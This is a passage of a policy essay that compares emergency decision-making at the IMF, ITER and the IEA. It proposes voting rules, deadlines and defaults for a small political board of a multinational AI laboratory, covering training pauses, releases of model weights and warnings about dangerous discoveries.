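The agency had prepared even more thoroughly for the Gulf War. On 11 January 1991 its governing board agreed on a plan to make extra oil available if fighting disrupted supplies. The war began on 17 January, and the agency activated the plan the same day. The governments could argue about amounts and methods before the war and only had to confirm the plan once the fighting started.

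An oil release is unusually easy to decide on quickly, though. Governments can refill their stocks, each one carries out its own share, and all members benefit from a lower oil price. A decision that is irreversible or places most of the burden on one member would probably take longer, even with the same preparation.

### What the fast cases had in common

The fast decisions by the IMF, the ITER project board and the IEA had three things in common.

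| | Resources already available | Agreed beforehand | Who could commit them |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMF emergency loans | the Fund's lending resources | types of loan, tests for borrowers and limits on amounts | directors, by majority vote |
| ITER design changes | the Reserve Fund | terms for using the fund | the Director-General and the heads of the domestic agencies |
| IEA oil release in 2022 | national oil stocks | the duty to hold stocks and the practice of joint releases | ministers |

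Gavi's committee also had members who could decide without first consulting those they represented, but its plans for the next pandemic suggest that it had too little money ready in 2020. WHO's committee can meet quickly but has no resources to commit. The Eumetsat states had plenty of time to discuss their satellites, but some delegates had to wait for their governments to authorise a decision.

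The IMF provides the best evidence that these conditions matter, because the same directors faced the same crisis in every case. They approved loans quickly under existing rules but could not agree on a new facility, and the members did not agree on new reserve assets until 2021. The board's size and meeting calendar cannot explain the difference. The comparison is imperfect, because the slow proposals were also more controversial.

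Four selected cases cannot show how standing bodies usually perform under pressure. The IMF's emergency lending is well known partly because it was fast, and an organization that fails to decide in time may leave no decision to evaluate. Two of the four cases provide little evidence about speed, because Gavi's record is confidential and WHO's committee only gives advice. ITER's project board consists of managers, so its success does not show that governments would have settled the same questions as quickly.

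Governments are more likely to pledge money, agree on criteria and give their representatives authority when they already want roughly the same thing. That agreement may be the real reason for the speed, in which case copying the arrangements would help less where governments disagree. The cases support the narrower claim that preparation can remove delays over money, rules and signatures once governments broadly agree on what to do. They provide little evidence that a small board can settle a serious political dispute within days.

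## A standing body for a multinational AI lab

The founders of a multinational AI laboratory could prepare for urgent decisions as the IMF and the IEA did. But most published plans for such a laboratory describe its council and management in some detail and include no body between them.

### What the published plans provide

*Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), written for the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, is the most detailed plan. It estimates that the laboratory would cost €30 to 35 billion in its first three years. The laboratory's top organ would be a Member Representative Board, which is a council despite its name because every member state has a representative on it. The Board would appoint the Executive Director, set the terms of membership and approve major steps in scaling up models or distributing them. Votes could depend partly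 on how much each state invests, and major decisions would need a weighted supermajority, though the plan doesn't specify its size.

Two boards of independent experts advise the states. The Mission Alignment Board audits whether the laboratory is keeping to its purpose. The Scaling and Deployment Board examines plans to enlarge or release models, and its members work outside the Executive Director's authority. Management reports to the states every quarter and otherwise runs the laboratory on its own.

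Under this structure, a few governments cannot act for the rest. If a model proved dangerous two weeks after a quarterly report, the experts could advise and the director could act, but political approval would have to come from all the members. There could be 33 of them if every state in the EU and the European Economic Area joined, along with the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Canada. The blueprint sets no deadline for assembling them.

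Petropoulos and colleagues expect the structure to need changing quickly. They propose a Responsible Governance Plan, which fixes triggers in advance and lists measures for each, such as tighter security or new bodies. A small political board could be one of these measures, but setting it up before the trigger would be safer, because a board that first meets during a crisis lacks clearances, mandates from its governments and experience. It is also not entirely clear who controls the plan. One passage requires the approval of both the states and the Executive Director, which would let management veto closer supervision of itself, while another leaves final approval to the states.

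Another group of plans is modelled on Intelsat, which governments set up in the 1960s to run communications satellites. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) includes a draft treaty in plain English. AGI here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. The project would have nine founding members. The United States would hold 52 per cent of the equity, which determines the votes, and the other eight founders would share 15 per cent. Every country with more than 1 per cent of the investment would sit on a board of governors.

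Most decisions would need a simple majority of votes, which the United States would hold alone. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members, so the United States would have to persuade at least five of the other eight founders. These decisions include when to deploy a model or release its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which anyone with a copy can use to run it).

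This arrangement speeds up ordinary business by leaving it to one government. For major decisions, the draft has no deadline, emergency procedure or smaller body. Forethought describes the note as work in progress, and its companion piece, *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, leaves membership and voting shares to future research.

Writers who take CERN as their model tend to describe only its Council. An essay from Chatham House, a British foreign policy institute, suggests CERN's governance as a template because CERN's many members make it hard for companies to capture. The essay describes the Council as deciding by simple majority, although many of its important decisions need a two-thirds majority or unanimity. Hoos and Irgens, who lead CAIRNE, a confederation of European AI laboratories, list six reasons for CERN's success, including its treaty, its purely public funding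 and its pairing of a scientific delegate with a political one. Neither text mentions CERN's Finance Committee.

Draft treaties to restrict AI come closer to having a standing body. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes postponing, potentially for decades, AI that is smarter than people at every mental task. According to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* (2026), an Executive Council could modify the agreement, and a technical body would keep its thresholds up to date. The council would consist of the United States and China at first, "and perhaps ultimately", so countries that joined later might never get a seat.

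A draft treaty on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has all three levels. Under Article III, a conference of all parties sets policy, adopts the budget, elects an Executive Council and considers the compliance problems that the council reports. A Technical Secretariat provides the staff. The Executive Council is an elected board in the usual sense. But the agency would police other people's AI development, so the board would not have to decide whether to continue one of the agency's own training runs.

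### Europe's "CERN for AI"

Ursula von der Leyen, the President of the European Commission, said in February 2025 that she had launched the idea of a CERN for AI. Hoos and Irgens object that the Commission then applied the label to projects nothing like CERN, such as large computing centres and a set of research grants. The EU invited bids for seven of the computing centres in July 2026 (Euronews, *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies*, 2026). In October the Commission added a scheme through which companies and foundations pledge models, data and computing time to researchers (The Brussels Times, *EU initiative pushes AI tools for science but demands ethical research*, 2026), but neither the centres nor the scheme is a laboratory that governments run together.

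A joint laboratory has taken longer. In November 2025 France, Germany and the Commission announced a European Frontier AI Initiative. It was due to start in late March 2026 and had the support of 30 leading researchers (Bertuzzi, 2026, *Europe’s planned pioneering AI lab attracts backing of 30 researchers*). The Centre for Future Generations' *Frontier AI initiative* urged the initiative's founders to move away from consensus decisions.

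On 2 December 2026, a larger group launched what looks like the same project under a new name. The European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) brings together Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland, with the Commission, according to the Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026). It combines public computing capacity with private money, including €800 million that partners have promised over five years (Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI*, 2026).

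The laboratory should open in the second quarter of 2027 with initial funding of more than €1 billion, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*. That sum is about 3 per cent of what Petropoulos and colleagues thought a CERN for AI would need in its first three years. Paperjam's Luxembourg report *IA* says the seven states have yet to settle exactly what each will contribute.

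### Four premises

The argument for giving a multinational laboratory a small political board rests on four premises:

1. Some reserved decisions arise faster than the council can meet.
2. A small board can decide in time.
3. The board's decision counts as political approval by the member states.
4. Management gains no power from the arrangement.

The argument holds only if all four conditions are met. A board that is fast but speaks only for its own members would fail the third, and a board that approves whatever the director sends it would fail the fourth.

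### Emergency councils by video

A council can meet by video, which weakens the first premise considerably. The IEA's 31 members agreed on an oil release within five days. The founders of an AI laboratory could go further and require each government to name someone who can join a call within 24 hours. All the states would then vote, so no one would have to argue about delegation.

This is clearly the better solution for EFAI, whose seven member states would form a full council no larger than a typical small board. The same is true of Forethought's nine founders, at least until other countries pay to join.

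Larger memberships have a harder time, mainly because of secrecy. A report on how a model broke into a simulated power grid should not go out over an ordinary video link, so every government would need a secure room and a cleared official on call day and night. Filling one post around the clock takes about five people, so 21 governments would need about 105 officials, while a board of seven would need about 35. A small country is unlikely to keep five cleared AI specialists on call when they may be needed only twice a year.

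The need for a board also depends on how often urgent reserved decisions arise. An emergency council meeting is good enough if they arise once every two years, and a board would have little to do in between. If they arise every month, ministers will soon send juniors to the calls in their place. Nobody knows the frequency because no such laboratory exists, though the founders partly control it by choosing how many decisions to reserve. The premise therefore holds for a laboratory with many members and frequent or highly secret decisions, but probably not for the one Europe is setting up.

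### Waiting for capitals

Even a small board can't decide until its members know what their governments want, and being small may not by itself make that faster. Suppose every government favours a proposal, and each independently has an 80 per cent chance of confirming this within 24 hours. A council of 21 that needs 14 votes has a 96 per cent chance of getting them in time. A board of seven that needs five votes has only an 85 per cent chance, because it has fewer members to fall back on when some are late.

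The board is faster only if its members are readier to vote than the average delegate. If each has a 95 per cent chance of being able to vote within the day, the probability of five votes rises to 99.6 per cent. Governments would have to give each member a written mandate to make this possible. The mandate might let the member order a pause on her own judgement and approve anything that meets conditions the council has set. For other decisions, it might require her to call a named minister, who would need a deputy who can answer at night.

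This reply works for questions that governments can foresee. No mandate would have spared South Africa's government the search for consensus at home over its IMF loan. If a model creates a kind of danger nobody had foreseen, seven governments may have to form a view with no earlier position to start from, and the board will be about as slow as the slowest member whose agreement it needs. The board can still act in time to stop things from getting worse while the governments decide.

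### Approval for states that are absent

With a board of seven, most member states have no seat and can say that they approved none of its decisions. The council can partly answer the legal side of this complaint by setting conditions in advance and leaving the board to judge whether the facts meet them. The answer also depends on the laboratory's legal form. Petropoulos and colleagues favour a joint undertaking, a type of research body that the EU can create under its treaties. The EU's courts could then presumably apply the Meroni limits on delegation to it, and might strike down a vaguely worded mandate for the board. States outside the EU might welcome that protection or dislike having EU judges decide the matter.

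A minister from a state without a seat on the board can easily defend a week's pause to her parliament, because the pause does little harm and the council can end it. She could hardly defend the release of a dangerous model to a government her country distrusts. The board's approval is therefore politically sufficient for temporary measures, but it carries less weight as decisions become harder to undo. A right to refer decisions to the council helps with cases between these extremes, provided every government receives a summary it is allowed to read.

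Petropoulos and colleagues would admit partial members, who pay less and work only on less sensitive projects. These states would have no vote on the council or the board, so creating a small board would not reduce their voting power. But their power grids are as exposed as those of full members, so they should at least receive the same warnings.

### Papers written by management

The fourth premise is the weakest. Board members would learn about an emergency from the people who run the laboratory, and would have only hours to read their account. IMF executive directors have two weeks to prepare and still rarely change what the staff submit. The laboratory's director could also decide when to call something urgent, and so choose whether it went to seven officials with little time to prepare or to a well-prepared council. The board's approval would then mainly give the director political cover.

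Several rules could reduce this influence:

- Evaluators who do not report to the director send their findings straight to the board. The proposed Scaling and Deployment Board could do this, since its experts already stand outside the director's authority.
- Any two board members can call a meeting, so management does not control the timing.
- Management has to submit at least two workable options with the costs of each.
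- If the board does not reach a decision, the outcome is the one that management did not ask for.

The last rule is the most useful because it does not depend on anyone's diligence. A director who wants to resume training gains nothing from submitting a confusing paper if training stays paused as a result. The rule is also blunt, since it will sometimes delay training when management is right to resume it.

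Even so, the board is not independent of the staff. The evaluators need access that management provides, and after a few years they will know the staff better than they know the governments. Management probably gains some power compared with a system in which the council debates every case in full. But without a board, the director would act first in a real emergency and explain later, so in that case the board restrains management. The premise is easier to defend as the narrower claim that management gains no new power to make lasting decisions.

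### Few votes to stop, many to proceed

A board does not have to require the same majority to stop work as to allow it. Forethought's draft builds a similar difference into the hardware. The leadership of every founding member would have access to kill switches for the data centres, but decrypting the weights would take two-thirds of the founders. This is mainly to prevent the United States from seizing the project, but the same idea is useful against accidents.

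The argument for letting a minority of directors order a pause is that a needless pause costs much less than a missed danger. Suppose a ten-day pause costs €20 million in idle computers, and continuing with a dangerous model would cause €10 billion of damage. The pause is then worthwhile if the chance of danger exceeds 0.2 per cent. If directors voted on that basis, they would support a pause at a risk of 1 per cent, and an ordinary majority would be enough. But real directors may well vote on whether they think the model is dangerous. If two out of seven think it is, the risk is probably far above 0.2 per cent.

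The number of votes needed for a pause can still be too low. In the table below, each director independently has a 5 per cent chance of calling for a pause when the model is harmless and a 60 per cent chance when it is dangerous.

| Votes needed for a pause | Board pauses a harmless model | Board pauses a dangerous model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 99.8% |
| 2 | 4% | 98% |
| 3 | 0.4% | 90% |
| 4 | 0.02% | 71% |

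Requiring two votes to stop the laboratory looks like the best choice under these assumptions. If one vote were enough, the board would stop the laboratory needlessly in almost a third of cases, and if an ordinary majority were required, it would miss more than a quarter of the dangerous models. These figures overstate the board's accuracy, however, because directors who have read the same misleading paper will all make the same mistake.

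A low threshold also makes abuse easier. Two governments could pause the laboratory until it placed a contract with their companies or hired their scientists. A pause ordered by two directors should therefore end after ten days unless a majority of the council confirms it. The two governments could order another, but they would have to justify it to the other members each time.

The calculation changes when a pause itself does harm. Suppose the laboratory's model is helping hospitals to repair software that criminals are attacking, and ten days without it would cause €1 billion of damage. The break-even risk then rises from 0.2 per cent to about 10 per cent, and the worries of two directors may no longer justify a pause. Competition can also make pausing harmful. If a less careful rival is a month behind, a long pause may give that rival the lead. Forethought thinks that the chance to pause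 for even a few months could be hugely valuable, but it is considering a project with a monopoly.

Doing nothing in such cases is also a decision that harms people, so the council has to settle beforehand, for each kind of decision, which mistake would be harder to repair.

### Rules for four decisions

The following rules are an illustration, and no organization uses them and none of the plans above proposes them. They use the earlier example of 21 states, seven directors who each represent three states, and a council that normally needs 14 votes.

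| Decision | Who decides | Votes needed | Deadline | If nobody decides | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign a computing contract above the ceiling | finance committee of all 21 states | 11 states that pay at least half the budget | five working days | no contract | auditors report within six months |
| Continue a training run past the threshold | board | six of seven directors | 72 hours | the run stays paused and the council meets | call-up within 24 hours, and permission ends after 30 days |
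| Release weights outside the membership | council | 17 states | none, but 30 days' notice | no release | independent tests before the vote |
| Postpone a warning about a dangerous discovery | board | six of seven directors | 72 hours | every member state receives the warning | council within 30 days |

The board needs six votes to give its approval because two directors are enough to order a pause. If five votes were enough for approval, the two directors who voted against it could immediately order a new pause.

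### A computing contract above the ceiling

Suppose management may sign contracts of up to €100 million, and a supplier offers €600 million worth of chips at a price that holds for ten days. Although the purchase is urgent, the finance committee should decide it rather than the small board. The papers are classified no higher than confidential, so every government can read them, and the states that pay have a fair claim to vote. The committee can hold a written vote in five working days without leaving any state out.

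By default, the laboratory does not buy. It might lose a good offer as a result, but management could pay the supplier to hold the price. An option priced at 0.5 per cent of the contract, or €3 million, would be well below the ceiling and would give the committee another month. Buying time is much cheaper than designing a special emergency procedure.

A contract to buy chips is a decision about safety as well as price if the chips would allow a larger training run than any the council has approved. Management should have to state in its proposal how much computing power the chips would add, and the council should decide whether that exceeds the approved limit. Otherwise the finance committee might approve the purchase without realizing that it was also authorizing a new generation of models.

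### A training run past an agreed threshold

Computing thresholds and capability thresholds need different procedures. Engineers know before a training run starts how much computing it will use. Forethought's draft sets a computing threshold that would require members to get approval for any training of their own above 10²⁷ arithmetical operations. A laboratory's council can approve a planned run of that size at an ordinary meeting. A small board would be most useful for capability thresholds, such as the ability to attack a power grid without human help, because these crossings are only discovered when someone tests the half-trained model.

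The procedure would have four steps:

1. The independent evaluators report that the model has passed the threshold. Training pauses automatically, without a vote.
2. The board has 72 hours to let training continue, under whatever safeguards it chooses from a list the council has approved.
3. Every government receives a summary, and any three can call the decision up to the council within the next 24 hours.
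4. If the board has not approved or three governments object, the council meets within ten days. It needs 14 votes to continue.

At €2 million a day for idle computers, a smooth approval costs €8 million and the longest route €28 million. Both sums are small compared with the laboratory budget of roughly €10 billion a year that Petropoulos and colleagues have in mind.

The six-vote rule makes absences a problem. If each director independently has a 5 per cent chance of being unreachable, two or more will be missing in about 4 per cent of cases, and training will stay paused simply because too few directors can vote. Each director should therefore have a deputy with the same clearance and mandate. The list of safeguards matters even more, because without it the board would be setting policy for 21 states in three days, and the objection about absent states would be fully justified.

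### Model weights outside the membership

Since nobody can take back a copy of the weights, the full council should decide before the transfer, by more than its usual majority. A release would need 17 votes, so any five states could block it. Governments would have a month to study the test results. The board's only role would be to hold back a release, by two votes, if new results appeared before the transfer.

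This is slow, and sooner or later someone will have a good reason to hurry. A friendly government under cyberattack might ask for the laboratory's best model to help defend its hospitals. The Centre for Future Generations' *Building CERN for AI*, the online edition of the blueprint, suggests a solution with its three stages of access. The laboratory would publish the weights of its safer models and license those of riskier ones to qualified firms. It would keep the most dangerous models on its own computers and let others use them remotely.

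The third method, remote use, suits an emergency because the laboratory can cut off access at any time. The council could authorize the board in advance to grant 30 days of access, by six votes, to governments on an agreed list. The government under attack would get help within a day or two, and the member states would still make the decision that cannot be reversed. A recipient could still misuse the model during the 30 days or learn from its answers how to build a similar one.

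The rules also need a means of enforcement. In Forethought's draft, each founding member holds part of the encrypted weights, if that proves technically feasible, so a majority that ignored the rules would still lack the other members' parts. An equivalent arrangement here would give each of the 21 states a part and require 17 states to unlock a copy for export. As with ESA's technology transfers, all this assumes that the laboratory owns its models.

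### A dangerous discovery

Suppose the laboratory is testing an unreleased model, and it finds mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. As far as anyone knows, no attacker is exploiting them yet. Newer encryption methods do not have these weaknesses, but banks, hospitals and governments would need many months to switch to them.

A private company that made such a discovery would have an obvious government to call first, and other countries would depend on what that government chose to pass on. A laboratory that belonged to 21 states would have no obvious government to call first, and telling its members in any order would favour some over others.

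Telling all 21 governments increases the risk of a leak. If each government independently had a 2 per cent chance of leaking the secret within a month, the chance of a leak would be 13 per cent with seven governments and 35 per cent with 21. Telling only the board would therefore be safer, but it would give the seven states on the board an enormous advantage over the other fourteen, because a government that knows how to break common encryption can read its neighbours' messages. A call-up right would not protect the fourteen, because they would not know the secret existed.

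Separating the warning from the method would reduce both risks. Within 72 hours, the cybersecurity agencies of all 21 states would learn which algorithms to replace and how urgently. The method would stay in the laboratory, and no government would receive it, including those on the board. A leaked warning would show attackers where to look, but it would do far less harm than a leaked method.

In this case the cautious default is to issue the warning, because silence leaves everyone exposed if somebody else with a similar model finds the same weaknesses. The warning therefore goes out unless six directors vote to postpone it. They could do so once, for up to seven days, for example to let a software maker finish a repair. If issuing the warning required six votes instead, two directors who wanted to keep an advantage could leave fourteen governments uninformed, even though the rule would look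 just as careful.

Warning the public is a separate decision, which the full council could make by 14 votes. Even an announcement without details could move markets, for example if investors began to doubt the encryption behind online banking or cryptocurrencies. Directors and officials who know of such a discovery beforehand could profit by trading on it, so their mandates should forbid this.

The states would also have to decide whether the research should continue. One member's intelligence agency might want the laboratory to stop, so that fewer people learn how to break the encryption. A pause would make a leak less likely, but it would not prevent others from making the same discovery, and it would delay the search for other algorithms that need replacing.

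Under the rules sketched here, the agency would have to persuade two board members to stop the work and, after ten days, a majority of the council. Asking the director would not be enough. This protects the laboratory from pressure by a single powerful state, but an agency with a good reason would have to share at least part of it with other governments, and might prefer to say nothing.
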